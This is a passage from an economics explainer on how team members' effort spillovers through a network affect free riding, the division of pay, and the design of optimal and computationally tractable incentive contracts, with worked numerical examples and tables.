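Ballester and colleagues define the "key player" as the person whose removal would reduce total effort the most. In the line, this is member 2. If member 2 stopped working but kept the same share, total effort would fall by 0.63, of which 0.16 would come from the other two working less. If member 1 stopped, it would fall by 0.49. The key player need not be the hardest worker, since someone who works slightly less may raise the others' effort more.

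An equilibrium exists only if this feedback dies out. If everyone has d links of weight 1, this requires βd to be below n under equal shares. The efficient plan counts every spillover in full, so it exists only if βd is below 1. Otherwise, more effort from everyone always adds more to output than to cost, and surplus has no maximum. No real team has unlimited surplus, so the formula is useful only for weaker interactions.

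### Why Holmström's contradiction survives

When β is positive, output rises at an increasing rate as all members work harder together. Border rules this out, but only to guarantee that marginal products are positive. The network team's marginal products are already positive at its efficient efforts, because each one equals the marginal cost of a positive effort, so the proof still applies.

In a team of four whose members are all linked to one another with weight 1, and with β equal to 0.2, the efficient effort is 2.5 each. At that point, one unit of effort adds 2.5 to output, so a member who reduces effort to 2.1 lowers output by 1 and saves 0.92 in effort cost. Any of the four could do this, so deterring them all requires pay cuts totaling 3.68, but under a balanced budget total pay falls only by the lost output, which is 1. The network makes each unit of effort more valuable to the team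 but also, at the efficient plan, more tiring for the member who supplies it, so the lost output and the saved effort cost grow together.

The adding-up condition holds too. Each member's ratio of marginal cost to marginal product equals that member's share, so with equal shares it is 1/4 in this team for any value of β. As long as everyone works, bonuses and quotas still can't do better than plain percentages, because output rises linearly with any one member's effort.

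### The same distortion at a higher price

When all n members have d links and equal shares, each chooses an effort of 1/(n − βd). The efficient effort is 1/(1 − βd). For the team of four, in which d is 3:

| | Substitutes, β = −0.2 | No spillovers | Complements, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort under equal shares | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Efficient effort | 0.63 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Surplus reached | 0.72 | 0.875 | 1.11 |
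| Best surplus | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| Fraction reached | 57% | 44% | 22% |

Complements make the team better off, but they raise what it could achieve much faster than what it does achieve. The fraction of the best surplus that the team loses is

((n − 1)/(n − βd))²,

which grows with βd. A member who considers working harder counts a quarter of the direct gain. Colleagues would respond to the extra work, but each of them also counts only a quarter of what their response would produce. Under the efficient plan, the chain of responses raises each effort from 1 to 2.5. Under equal shares, it raises it only from 0.25 to 0.29.

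A larger team makes this worse, because when everyone works with everyone else, a new member adds links as well as diluting the shares. In the next table, β is 0.1.

| Members | Surplus reached | Best surplus | Fraction reached | Fraction without spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 72% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.02 | 4.17 | 24% | 36% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 50 | 2% | 19% |

Ten people working separately would produce a total surplus of 5, or 0.5 each, compared with 1.09 together, even though the team could reach 50 with efficient effort. Under equal shares, no team of three or more in which everyone has the same number of links can produce more surplus than its members would separately, as long as βd is below 1. A pair can, if β is above about 0.38. Within this model, complementarity gives people a strong reason to work together but does not make an equal partnership worthwhile in these larger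 teams. Real partners have other reasons to work together, such as sharing an office or a reputation, which the formula leaves out.

When efforts are complements, stronger spillovers increase both the gain from Holmström's remedy of bringing in an outsider and the fee, or bond, that each member must pay. In the team of four with β at 0.2, giving every member the full value of the output in return for a fee would increase the surplus by 3.89, compared with 1.125 without spillovers. For the outsider to break even, each member would have to pay about 13 instead of 3.

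#### Substitutes

Two salespeople who call on the same customers are substitutes, since a visit by one leaves less for the other to sell. Free riding harms such a team less because much of the missing work would have duplicated somebody else's. The remaining effort is also more productive. In the first table, a unit of effort adds 0.87 to output under equal shares but would add only 0.63 if everyone worked efficiently. Even so, the members' surplus is lower than in either of the other teams.

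If substitution is strong enough, only one member should work, and the free-rider problem disappears. With β at −1.5, a pair does best if one member works at 1 and the other doesn't work, because any work by the second would reduce output. Giving all the output to the member who works then balances the budget and leads to efficient effort. Holmström's theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that every member's efficient effort is positive.

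### Why the weakest link is different

A two-person team whose output depends on the weaker contribution can reach efficiency with equal shares, but stronger complementarity in the network increases the shortfall from efficiency. The results differ because they depend on two separate features of production.

One is returns to scale. In the network formula with positive β, doubling everyone's effort more than doubles output, so the efficient effort moves further away as β rises. Complementarity need not have this effect. Suppose a pair produces

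y = a₁ + a₂ − (k/2)(a₁ − a₂)²,

so that the members lose output when their efforts don't match. A higher k makes the efforts stronger complements, but doubling two equal efforts exactly doubles output. The efficient effort is then 1 and the equilibrium effort under equal shares is 1/2 for every k. The pair reaches 75% of the best surplus however costly a mismatch is, just as it did with the smooth technologies considered earlier.

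The other feature is the kink in weakest-link output. With the same scaling, a weakest-link pair produces a₁ + a₂ − |a₁ − a₂|, so the penalty is proportional to the mismatch, not to its square. Suppose both members work at 1, and one drops to 0.99. With k at 10, the smooth penalty is only 0.0005 and output falls by 0.0105. The shirker loses half of that in pay but saves 0.00995 in effort cost. With weakest-link production, output falls by 0.02, so the shirker loses 0.01 in pay, slightly more than the effort cost saved. The smooth penalty is heavy for large departures but very small for the small ones that undermine efficient effort.

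Members' reactions to small changes can be analysed in a similar way without the quadratic formula. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2026) allows almost any smooth technology and defines the network by how much a little more effort from one member changes another's marginal product at the current equilibrium. These effects and the marginal products themselves are all one needs to know about the technology to characterise the employer's best contract. They are less informative about efficiency. In the team of four, the efficient effort is more than eight times the equilibrium effort, and measurements taken near the equilibrium can't establish how productive people would be that far away.

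### Spillovers that never enter the joint output

Colleagues can also affect one another in ways that the team's accounts don't record. A good colleague may make the work less tiring or the office more pleasant. In the model of *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace*, output is just the sum of the efforts, and the spillover lowers each member's private cost:

cost of member i = aᵢ²/2 − λaᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼaⱼ.

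If λ is half of β, total surplus depends on the efforts in the same way as before, so the efficient plan is unchanged. The members' incentives, however, differ. The following figures are for the team of four.

| | Spillover in joint output, β = 0.2 | Spillover in private costs, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient effort | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best surplus | 5 | 5 |
| Effort with a quarter share each | 0.29 | 0.36 |
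| Surplus with a quarter share each | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Effort if each receives all extra output | 2.5 | 1.43 |
| Surplus if each receives all extra output | 5 | 4.08 |

With quarter shares, the private spillover does slightly better because a member keeps the full benefit of easier work but only a quarter of the extra output from more productive work.

The ranking reverses if an outsider gives every member the full value of each extra unit of output. Members then take account of everything they add to output. That is all that matters in the first column, but in the second their effort also makes their colleagues' work easier, and they aren't paid for that. At the efficient plan, one more unit of a member's effort adds 1 to output and saves the other three members a total of 0.75. Each member's pay would therefore need to rise by 1.75 for every extra unit of output, so the four slopes would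 have to add up to 7, compared with 4 in Holmström's setting and 1 under a balanced budget. A group bonus could still work, because the threat of losing it doesn't depend on a slope. A bonus of 2 for each member would be enough here and would use 8 of the team's output of 10.

Measuring each person's output separately doesn't solve this problem either. Claveria Mayol (2024), in *Moral Hazard with Network Effects*, studies workers whose individual results the employer can see and whose efforts raise one another's private benefit from working. These links can be one-way. Suppose each unit of member 2's effort lowers the marginal cost of effort for members 1 and 3 by 0.2, while their effort doesn't affect member 2's cost. If each member is paid exactly what they produce, member 2 works at 1, below the efficient level of 1.52. In the additive team without spillovers, the same pay would be both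 balanced and efficient.

Harmful private spillovers can repair the free-rider problem. For example, two researchers might split the income from their joint work equally and share one instrument. Each unit of effort by one adds 1 to income but causes delays that reduce the other's payoff by 0.5. The net gain to the pair is 0.5 per unit, so the efficient effort is 1/2. Each researcher chooses exactly this effort, because ignoring the colleague's half of the income offsets ignoring the delay. With n members, the two effects cancel exactly only if each unit of effort harms the others by a total of 1 − 1/n, which would be a coincidence. Still, some free riding may be useful in teams whose members get in one another's way.

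### Public goods on a network

Some groups have no joint income to divide. Neighbours who clear snow, or programmers who publish tools, provide benefits in kind to whoever is close enough to use them. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, find that every network then has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride, and that in many networks all the equilibria are like this. The contributors in such an equilibrium form a maximal independent set, in which no two contributors are linked and everyone else is linked to at least one contributor. A working paper that Kundu co-wrote in 2021 extends this analysis to several goods.

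Such specialisation can be efficient if the contributors have many neighbours between them, but a new link can make it less efficient. Suppose two offices each have a manager and three assistants, and the assistants exchange documents only with their own manager. Everyone needs a guide to some new software, can use one written by a direct contact, and will write one if no contact has. If both managers write guides, two guides serve all eight people. If the managers then start exchanging documents with each other, one can stop writing and use the other's guide, but the three assistants in that office must each write their own, so the group writes four guides. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that welfare can be higher when a network lacks some links.

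In the output-sharing team with complements and fixed shares, by contrast, a stronger link makes everybody better off, because members have more reason to work when those they are linked to work harder. When efforts are substitutes, they have less reason to work. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, show that the shape of the network determines how extreme the outcome is. Depending on the network's lowest eigenvalue, a number computed from the table of links, either there is a single equilibrium or every stable equilibrium leaves some people doing nothing.

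#### Trading favours

People in such a group could agree to contribute more in exchange for each other's help. In *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, Elliott and Golub (2018) measure the scope for such deals with a benefits matrix B, whose entry Bᵢⱼ is how much extra effort i would supply in return for one more unit from j. If two neighbours would each give two units to receive one, both gain when both do a little more. In general, a plan in which everyone contributes is efficient exactly when the largest eigenvalue of B is 1. If it is larger, some combination of increases in effort would benefit everyone, and if it is smaller, everyone would gain by doing less.

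This eigenvalue depends on cycles, because anyone who does a favour must get one back, directly or through others. In one of their examples, member 3 can help members 1 and 2 a great deal, and member 1 can help member 2 a great deal, but neither 1 nor 2 can help member 3 in return. Member 4 and the other three can help each other only slightly. Yet member 4 is the only essential member, because every cycle passes through him and no mutually beneficial exchange of favours is possible without him.

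They also study agreements in which people contribute in proportion to the value of the help they receive. Indirect benefits can then matter more than direct ones. In an example with a team of three, every member would prefer to recruit someone who helps only member 3, because the extra help leads member 3 to contribute more, which benefits the other two. However, Jain (2017) finds that an efficient agreement about contributions doesn't guarantee efficient prior investment in the technology that makes those contributions productive.

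#### Paying neighbours for their effort

Money removes the need for cycles, since members 1 and 2 could pay member 3. Efficiency then requires that the benefits to everyone else from a person's last unit of effort add up to its cost. Elliott and Golub describe personalised prices, called Lindahl prices, that achieve this. Each person pays every other person a price per unit of the other's effort, which reflects the payer's marginal benefit from it. All payments are between members, so they balance whatever anyone does.

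The team of four with β at 0.2 could use the same method. At the efficient plan, a unit of effort adds 2.5 to output, and each member's quarter share is 0.625. If each of a member's three colleagues also paid that member 0.625 per unit of effort, the member would gain 2.5 from the last unit, which equals its marginal cost. Everyone would supply 2.5 units of effort, and the payments between any two members would cancel out.

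Holmström's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the payments depend on individual efforts, but a court can't verify those efforts. Neighbours may be able to enforce such payments informally, since they often see one another's work, but in a team that shares its output, members who can't see the effort also benefit from it. In the line of three, member 1's last unit of effort should be worth 3 to the team, 1 to each member. If only member 2 can see it, member 2 will voluntarily pay at most 1 for it, and member 3, who gains just as much, won't know what to pay for. Member 1 then counts at most two thirds of the gain. Where benefits reach direct neighbours only, as with the software guides, those who benefit are more likely to see the effort.

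The parties must also know how much each of them values the others' efforts, and be able to commit to what they agree. Elliott and Golub assume both in a bargaining game where people take turns proposing the ratios in which everyone should contribute. Each of the others either vetoes the proposal or names the most they would contribute on those terms. In every efficient equilibrium, the participants immediately agree on the outcome that Lindahl prices would produce.

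If a court can verify the benefits each person receives, those benefits might provide some of the missing evidence about effort, as separate accounts did for the law firm with offices in two cities. A team that pools everything into one sum loses this information.

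## How should pay be divided when members affect one another through a network?

A partnership that can base pay only on its joint output must still decide what percentage each member gets. Equal shares don't reflect who makes whom more productive. In the line of three members, member 2 works with both of the others, each link has weight 1, and β is 0.5. Equal shares give this team an output of 1.49. Giving half of the output to member 2 and a quarter each to members 1 and 3 raises output to 1.56, the highest that any split can achieve.

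### Balanced neighbourhoods

When shares are equal, giving member 2, whose effort encourages both colleagues, one more percentage point adds about 0.027 to output, while giving it to member 1 adds only 0.019. The team can therefore raise output by moving points from the outer members to member 2, at the centre. This stops helping once member 2 holds half, because a further point then adds 0.024 whoever gets it.

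Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the division with the highest output always has a simple property. For every member who holds a share, the neighbours' shares, weighted by the strength of the links, add up to the same number:

Σⱼ Gᵢⱼαⱼ = h for every member i with αᵢ > 0.

In the line, member 2's two neighbours hold a quarter each, and the only neighbour of members 1 and 3 holds a half, so each member's neighbours hold a total of h = 1/2. The condition concerns what a member's neighbours receive, and member 2 needs a large share because members 1 and 3 have no other neighbour to encourage them.

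When neighbourhoods balance in this way, each member's effort is αᵢ/(1 − βh), so efforts are in proportion to shares. If the shares add up to 1, output is

y = 1/(1 − βh) + βh/(2(1 − βh)²).

This rises with h, so the team should choose the balanced division with the largest h. That division doesn't depend on β, the strength of the spillovers, although efforts and output do.

If G̃ is the table of links among the members who hold shares, and it has an inverse, the balance condition gives the shares directly:

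α = h G̃⁻¹1,

where 1 is a list of ones and h makes the shares add up to 1. The line has no such inverse, which is why members 1 and 3 can divide their half between them in any way without changing output.

### Why some members get nothing

All three members now work with one another, but their links differ in strength. The link between members 1 and 2 has weight 1, the link between 1 and 3 has weight 0.8, and the link between 2 and 3 varies. β is still 0.5.

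| Weight of the link between 2 and 3 | Shares of members 1, 2 and 3 | Output | Member 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 45%, 39%, 16% | 1.58 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 41%, 36%, 23% | 1.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 36%, 36%, 27% | 1.70 | 0.49 |

Member 3 gets a share only if the links to members 1 and 2 add up to more than the link between those two, which has weight 1. Suppose members 1 and 2 hold half each and therefore work equally hard. A unit of effort from member 1 gains from one colleague through the link of weight 1, while a unit from member 3 gains from two colleagues through weaker links. If the weaker links add up to less than 1, member 3's effort is worth less and also encourages less effort in others, so any share given to member 3 would raise output more if it stayed with member 1 or 2.

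In the table, strengthening the link between members 2 and 3 from 0.2 to 0.4 raises output but lowers member 2's payoff from 0.56 to 0.48. This happens because member 3 becomes worth paying, and most of that pay comes out of member 2's share. If shares were fixed, everyone would gain from a stronger link. But if the team revises its shares to suit the network, a member may have reason to avoid a useful working relationship.

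Dasaratha and colleagues find that the gain in output from slightly strengthening a link is proportional to the product of the two members' shares. In the second row of the table, slightly strengthening the link between members 1 and 2 raises output 2.8 times as much as doing the same for the link between members 2 and 3. A manager who cares only about output should therefore improve cooperation between people who already hold large shares.

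### Close-knit teams

Members who hold shares are never more than two links apart. Suppose two of them were further apart. They would have no neighbour in common, so their neighbours would form two separate groups. Because the two members hold shares themselves, these groups together would hold less than the whole output, and at least one group would hold less than half. Balance would then require h to be below w/2, where w is the weight of the strongest link in the network. But the team could reach exactly w/2 by splitting the output equally between the two members joined by that link.

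A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. When all links are equally strong, giving equal shares to the members of a largest clique, and nothing to anyone else, maximizes output. With links of weight 1, a clique of k members has h = (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for a pair, 2/3 for a trio and 3/4 for a group of four.

The reason is that the team can move shares between unlinked members, as it can between members 1 and 3 in the line. If two shareholders have no link to each other, balance means that each one's neighbours hold the same total share, so the team can move all of one member's share to the other without changing output. Repeating this leaves a group of shareholders who are all linked to one another.

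These results depend on the members being equally productive on their own. If they are not, a team has to weigh each member's individual productivity against their links to others. Dasaratha and colleagues show that links alone determine how pay should be divided only as spillovers become very strong.

### More output, but not more surplus

A division that maximises output can be a poor one for the people who do the work. In the line with β at 0.5:

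| Shares of members 1, 2 and 3 | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.56 | 1.11 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| 28.5%, 43%, 28.5% | 1.54 | 1.23 |

The second and third divisions give the same output because member 2 responds only to the combined effort of members 1 and 3. That effort costs 0.22 if member 1 supplies all of it, but 0.11 in total if members 1 and 3 supply half each. Paying a single pair, which is a largest clique in this network, therefore leaves the team with less surplus than equal shares would.

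Suppose ten people work together, each with all but one of the others, and all links have weight 1. The largest cliques have five members. If β is 0.5, paying one such clique gives the same output as paying all ten equally, 2.22, but lowers the surplus from 2.08 to 1.94. If the links within one clique were slightly stronger, an owner who wanted to maximise output would strictly prefer to pay only those five people and make them work twice as hard.

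None of these divisions comes close to solving the free-rider problem. The best percentages raise the line's surplus from 1.21 to 1.23, while the best possible surplus is 5. The network matters more when one person works with many others. If a centre is linked to nine colleagues who have no links among themselves, giving the centre half and splitting the rest equally among the others raises surplus from 1.12 to 1.31.

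### An employer who keeps the remainder

An employer who keeps whatever the members don't receive must also decide how much to give them in total. Without spillovers, an employer who pays each member of the line a percentage of output maximizes profit by giving away 50%, which leaves a profit of 0.25. With β at 0.5, the best total is about 56% and the profit is 0.31, because each percentage point given to a member now also encourages that member's colleagues and so raises output more. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that stronger complements always raise the best total if the project's value rises linearly with the team's performance. If better performance has diminishing returns, the best total can rise or fall.

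If luck played no part and output could take any value, an employer would do much better with a group bonus than with percentage pay. The line's efficient output is 22, and the efficient efforts cost its members 4.5, 8 and 4.5. Bonuses of 5, 9 and 5 for reaching an output of 22 would make efficient effort an equilibrium and leave the employer 3. The target and the smallest possible bonuses would depend on the network, but nobody would need to work out how much a little more effort from one member encourages the others. If the members were rich and indifferent to risk, the employer could instead charge each of them a fee and pay each the full value of the output.

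The July 2026 version of *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, by Dasaratha and colleagues, makes assumptions that rule out both solutions. The team's performance is a single number that determines the odds of a limited set of outcomes, such as success and failure, so there is no exact output target that would reveal any shortfall. Pay cannot be negative, and members may dislike risk. Under these conditions, incentive pay always costs the employer something, so it matters who gets it.

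#### Where the next dollar should go

Suppose the employer promises member i one more dollar if outcome s occurs. Its effect on the team's performance has three parts.

- **Productivity.** The more a little extra effort from member i adds to performance, the more that effort changes the chance of earning the dollar.
- **Responsiveness.** The member works harder if an extra dollar is worth a lot to him or her, and if the marginal cost of effort rises slowly.
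- **Centrality.** The extra effort encourages or discourages colleagues, who affect other colleagues in turn. Centrality adds up the effect of all these responses on performance, and gives more weight to responses from productive people.

At an optimal contract, the product

productivity × centrality × responsiveness

is the same for every member whom the employer pays after outcome s. If it were higher for one member than for another, the employer could move a dollar from the second to the first, spend the same amount and get better performance. In the equal-share line, productivity times centrality is 2.7 for member 2 and 1.9 for the others, which is why moving points towards the centre raises output.

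The derivation assumes that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the contract. All three quantities depend on the contract already in place, so the result is better suited to testing a contract than to designing one. If a contract fails the test, the employer learns in which direction to change pay, but not by how much.

The employer must also know the spillovers between members. Dasaratha and colleagues find that modest measurement errors do little harm when spillovers are moderate. But when spillovers are strong and the team consists of two groups with few links between them, even a tiny error can mislead the employer about which group responds more to pay.

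#### Individual talent or collaboration

Some people produce a lot alone, while others mainly make their colleagues more productive. Dasaratha and colleagues consider a team of four with two people of each type. The first two are twice as productive alone as the second two, who are twice as good at complementing others. For all four, the value of money is proportional to its square root, so an extra dollar matters less the more they have.

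With very weak spillovers, the employer should pay the individually talented pair about 16 times as much as the collaborative pair. With intermediate spillovers, the two pairs should receive about the same, and with strong spillovers, the collaborative pair should receive much more. The differences are large because optimal pay depends on the square of each ability, and because each extra dollar is worth less to the person receiving it, which widens the gap in dollars further.

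In this example, an employer who sets pay as if spillovers did not exist can lose most of the available profit when spillovers are strong. The example is close to a worst case because the people who are most productive alone are also the least collaborative. If the most productive people were also the most collaborative, an employer who ignored spillovers would still misjudge total pay but would give the money to roughly the right people.

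#### How unequal pay should be

In other teams, complementarity involves the whole group and not particular pairs. For the technologies with a constant elasticity of substitution, Dasaratha and colleagues find an exact rule. If γᵢ is the weight of member i's effort in production, optimal pay after success is proportional to γᵢ raised to the power of the elasticity. Suppose one of two members has twice the weight of the other:

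| Elasticity of substitution | Division of pay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% and 48% |
| 0.5 | 59% and 41% |
| 1 | 67% and 33% |
| 2 | 80% and 20% |
| 4 | 94% and 6% |

When one person's work can easily replace another's, the employer does best by concentrating pay on the more important member. When both contributions are essential, extra effort from one member achieves little unless the other keeps up. The rule assumes that members have the same effort costs. In the earlier weakest-link example, those costs differed, and the larger share went to the member who found the work harder.

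### Fixed salaries and risk

Many firms pay employees a fixed salary plus an amount that varies with results. The employer can adjust the salary until the job is just worth taking, so incentive pay doesn't force the employer to pay more than is needed to attract employees. It still exposes employees to luck, however, and the employer has to compensate them for that risk. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* analyses such contracts for a team with joint output in which colleagues lower one another's private effort costs.

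The table shows how much each worker's pay should rise for an extra unit of joint output in a chain of five workers, like the rows of supermarket cashiers that economists have studied. Each worker's effort makes work easier for the next worker (λ = 0.4) but does not affect the one behind. In the table, "risk" means workers' aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of output.

| Worker | No risk | Risk of 10 |
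|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.091 |

Without risk, worker 2 should have the strongest incentive, even though worker 1 is the most central because worker 1's effort reaches all the others. Each worker receives the full value of an extra unit of output and also needs a reward for helping the next worker. That help is worth more when the next worker works harder. Worker 3, in the middle of the chain, works hardest, so worker 2's help is worth the most. The workers' incentive rates add up to more than 10, so they would have to pay large fixed fees to an outsider.

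When risk is high, every unit of incentive pay is expensive whoever receives it, so the firm instead gives the strongest incentives to the people whose effort spreads furthest. The paper proves that once risk is large enough, incentives follow centrality exactly. Giving the best-connected people the steepest bonuses is therefore right only when risk is high.

Firms often have to give everyone with the same job title the same contract. When spillovers are weak relative to risk, this reduces surplus in proportion to the variance of centrality within each job group, multiplied by the group's size. Uniform pay does not reduce surplus if people with the same title are equally central, however much they differ from people with other titles.

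The paper also covers teams with several modules, such as the stages of an assembly line, where output depends on the weakest module. Suppose a senior engineer has to approve the work of nine others, and approving it takes as much total effort as doing it. Without peer effects, the senior engineer needs nine times as steep an incentive as each of the others, because nobody shares the work of approval. When every worker is a separate module, those who receive the least help from colleagues find it hardest to keep up, so the firm should favour them over those who give the most help.

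Claveria Mayol studies similar contracts when the employer can measure each person's output. A stronger link between members then never reduces anyone's incentive pay. It can with equity shares, because one member's larger percentage has to come from somebody else. A member's ability and position can still have opposite effects on incentive pay. In one of the paper's examples, three members form a line, and work is twice as burdensome for the central member as for the outer two.

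| Strength of peer effects | Incentive of each outer member | Incentive of the central member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.50 |

When peer effects are weak, the employer gives stronger incentives to the people who find work easy. If peer effects are strong enough, the employer gives them to the central member instead, even if that person finds work harder, because their influence on the others matters more. An employer who can choose people's positions in the network does better by putting someone who finds work easy at the center.

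### Making everyone join in every equilibrium

Under the contracts above, the desired efforts are an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. When people benefit from one another's participation, there may also be an equilibrium in which nobody takes part. Bernstein and Winter (2012), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, look for the cheapest payments that rule out this second equilibrium. In their model, members only choose whether to join a project, and the organiser can pay each person for joining, so the problem does not involve hidden effort.

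Suppose joining costs each of three people 10, and each benefits from the others' presence as follows:

| | If 1 joins | If 2 joins | If 3 joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to member 1 | | 3 | 1 |
| Benefit to member 2 | 4 | | 3 |
| Benefit to member 3 | 5 | 2 | |

Payments of 6, 3 and 3 are enough if everybody expects the others to join, but nobody will join for these sums if everybody expects the others to stay away. To prevent this, the organiser can pay member 1 the full 10, so that member 1 joins whatever the others do. Member 3 can then count on member 1 and needs only 5. Member 2 can count on both and needs only 3. The total is 18, plus about a cent each to break ties.

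The order matters, and Bernstein and Winter find the best one by comparing members in pairs, as in a sports tournament. Member 3 "beats" member 2 because member 3's presence is worth 3 to member 2, while member 2's presence is worth only 2 to member 3. Member 1 beats both. The winner of each pair should come earlier in the order and receive more, because the organiser can then subtract the larger of the two benefits from the loser's pay. In larger groups the results can form a circle, and the organiser has to choose which ones to disregard.

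General popularity is a worse guide to the order. Member 2 benefits the others by a total of 5 and member 3 benefits them by only 4, but ranking members by these totals would cost 19. Certainty costs 6 more than relying on optimistic expectations, which is the sum of the smaller benefit in each of the three pairs. Certainty is therefore cheaper when relationships are lopsided. If the members of every pair benefit each other equally, all orders cost the same, and the organiser has to treat equals differently for no reason they would recognise.

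Shopping centres seem to follow this pattern. Bernstein and Winter cite 2005 data showing that large "anchor" stores, which draw customers to their smaller neighbours, occupied more than 58% of the space but paid only 10% of the rent.

In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan extends this approach to a large class of problems, including networks and public goods, and finds the best scheme for an organiser who expects people to settle on a bad equilibrium. Unequal treatment may be avoidable. In Yuan (2026), *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, team members publicly choose between the messages "collaborate" and "monopolize", and their choices determine the bonuses paid after success. Once members repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies, the only remaining outcome is that everyone works, at the lowest possible cost and with bonuses that don't discriminate between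 members.

### Credit divided after the event

Researchers and police agencies often work for recognition, and the public decides who deserves it only after they succeed. In *Regulating Spillovers in Teamwork*, Ozerturk and Yildirim (2024) study how this affects two colleagues of different ability. Member i exerts effort aᵢ at a cost of aᵢ²/(2kᵢ), where a higher kᵢ means greater ability. Each unit of a colleague's effort adds t units to the member's own contribution, so member 1 contributes a₁ + ta₂. The team's chance of success is the sum of the two contributions. The public can't see efforts, but it knows both abilities, infers each member's effort from them, and divides the credit in proportion to contributions.

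If somebody could commit to a division in advance, the best one would be in proportion to ability, whatever the spillover rate t. With abilities of 0.14 and 0.08, the abler member should get 64%. The public's division depends on t instead:

| Spillover rate | Credit of the abler member | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 64% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 51% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.33 |

When spillovers are weak, the public gives most of the credit to the person who worked harder. The abler member expects this and works too much, while the other nearly gives up. When spillovers are strong, each person's contribution contains much of the other's effort, so the public divides the credit almost equally and the abler member works too little. The two divisions agree at

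t = 1/(1 + k₁/k₂ + k₂/k₁),

which is never above 1/3. Ozerturk and Yildirim conclude that an organisation might limit communication between colleagues even if better communication cost nothing.

According to the formula, at a spillover rate of 0.3 the members choose the best efforts that any division of credit could produce at that rate. But spillovers also make effort more productive, and in the example this matters far more than the distortion of credit, so surplus more than doubles if the rate rises from 0.3 to 1. Limiting spillovers would help only if they did some other harm, or if a policy could make contributions easier to tell apart without making the work less productive.

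Concern about credit may do more damage when people choose their colleagues. Suppose somebody with an ability of 0.1 has an idea, the spillover rate is 0.15, and possible partners have abilities of up to 0.21. With the best partner, the project has a 23% chance of success, but its originator would get only 22% of the credit. Ozerturk and Yildirim calculate that the originator does better to pick a partner with an ability of 0.07. The chance of success falls to 12%, but the originator gets 70% of the credit. Less able people are also less willing to invite anybody. If one person is at least three times as able as a colleague, the abler one gains from working together at any spillover rate, but the less able one will invite the other only if the rate is high enough.

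### Can anyone compute the best contract?

Choosing whom to pay is hard because each member's value depends on who else is in the team. Suppose an employer earns 1 if a project succeeds, and each of three identical people can work at a cost of 0.05. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one person works, 0.7 if two work and 0.8 if all three work.

| Workers | Bonus each needs after success | Employer's expected profit | Surplus |
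|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.65 |

A worker's bonus has to equal the cost of effort divided by what that worker adds to the chance of success. Each new colleague reduces what the others add, so the employer has to pay everybody more. The employer therefore hires only one of the three workers, although all three should work.

In general, if f(S) is the chance of success when the group S works, and f(i|S∖{i}) is what member i adds to it, the employer's profit is

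f(S) × (1 − Σ cᵢ/f(i|S∖{i})),

with the sum running over the members of S. Trying every group is easy for ten candidates, who can form 1,023 teams, but not for fifty, who can form more than a thousand trillion. Computer scientists therefore ask what an algorithm can guarantee in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

When each additional worker adds less than the one before, as in the table, *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) proves that an algorithm can always secure at least a fixed fraction of the best possible profit, however many candidates there are. It only needs to look up particular groups' chances of success. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey, outlines the method. If most of the profit comes from one person, the algorithm can find that person directly. Otherwise, it assigns each candidate a price, finds a group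 that is worth its total price, and removes members so that those who remain add enough to justify their bonuses.

In *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024) extend the guarantee to members who can each choose among many actions, provided the algorithm can also look up which actions would be best at given prices. They also prove that no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best profit in every case, even when each member only chooses whether to work.

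Equal pay adds another difficulty, because if one member needs a large bonus, everyone must receive it. When workers add less to larger teams, the algorithm in *Fair Team Contracts* (2025) achieves at least 24.9% of the best profit possible under equal shares. It tries all small teams and shrinks larger ones by repeatedly dropping the person who adds least. Cutting a team from k members to j this way preserves at least j/k of its original chance of success.

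Good contracts are much harder to find when actions are complements. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* that no fast algorithm can then guarantee any fraction of the best profit, however small, even for a team of two. This holds unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The same problem is easy with a single worker, who only adds actions as pay rises, so there are no more contracts worth considering than there are actions. With two workers, the employer can raise one person's pay while lowering the other's, and that number can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of actions.

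For a broad class of projects without complements, in which a group never achieves more than its parts could achieve separately, Ezra and colleagues give an algorithm for setting pay. The best possible profit is at most about √n times the profit this algorithm achieves, where n is the number of members, and no fast algorithm can do better in general. Paying everyone equally also reduces profit by at most about a factor of √n, so for a team of 100 it could cost the employer about nine tenths of the profit in the worst case.

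The network of equity shares has a similar difficulty. When all links are equally strong, the highest possible output determines the size of the largest clique, and no known algorithm finds that size quickly for all large networks. These are worst cases, though. A partnership of ten can check every possible team on an ordinary computer. It will find it much harder to learn how strongly its members affect one another.

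## What do experiments and firm data show?

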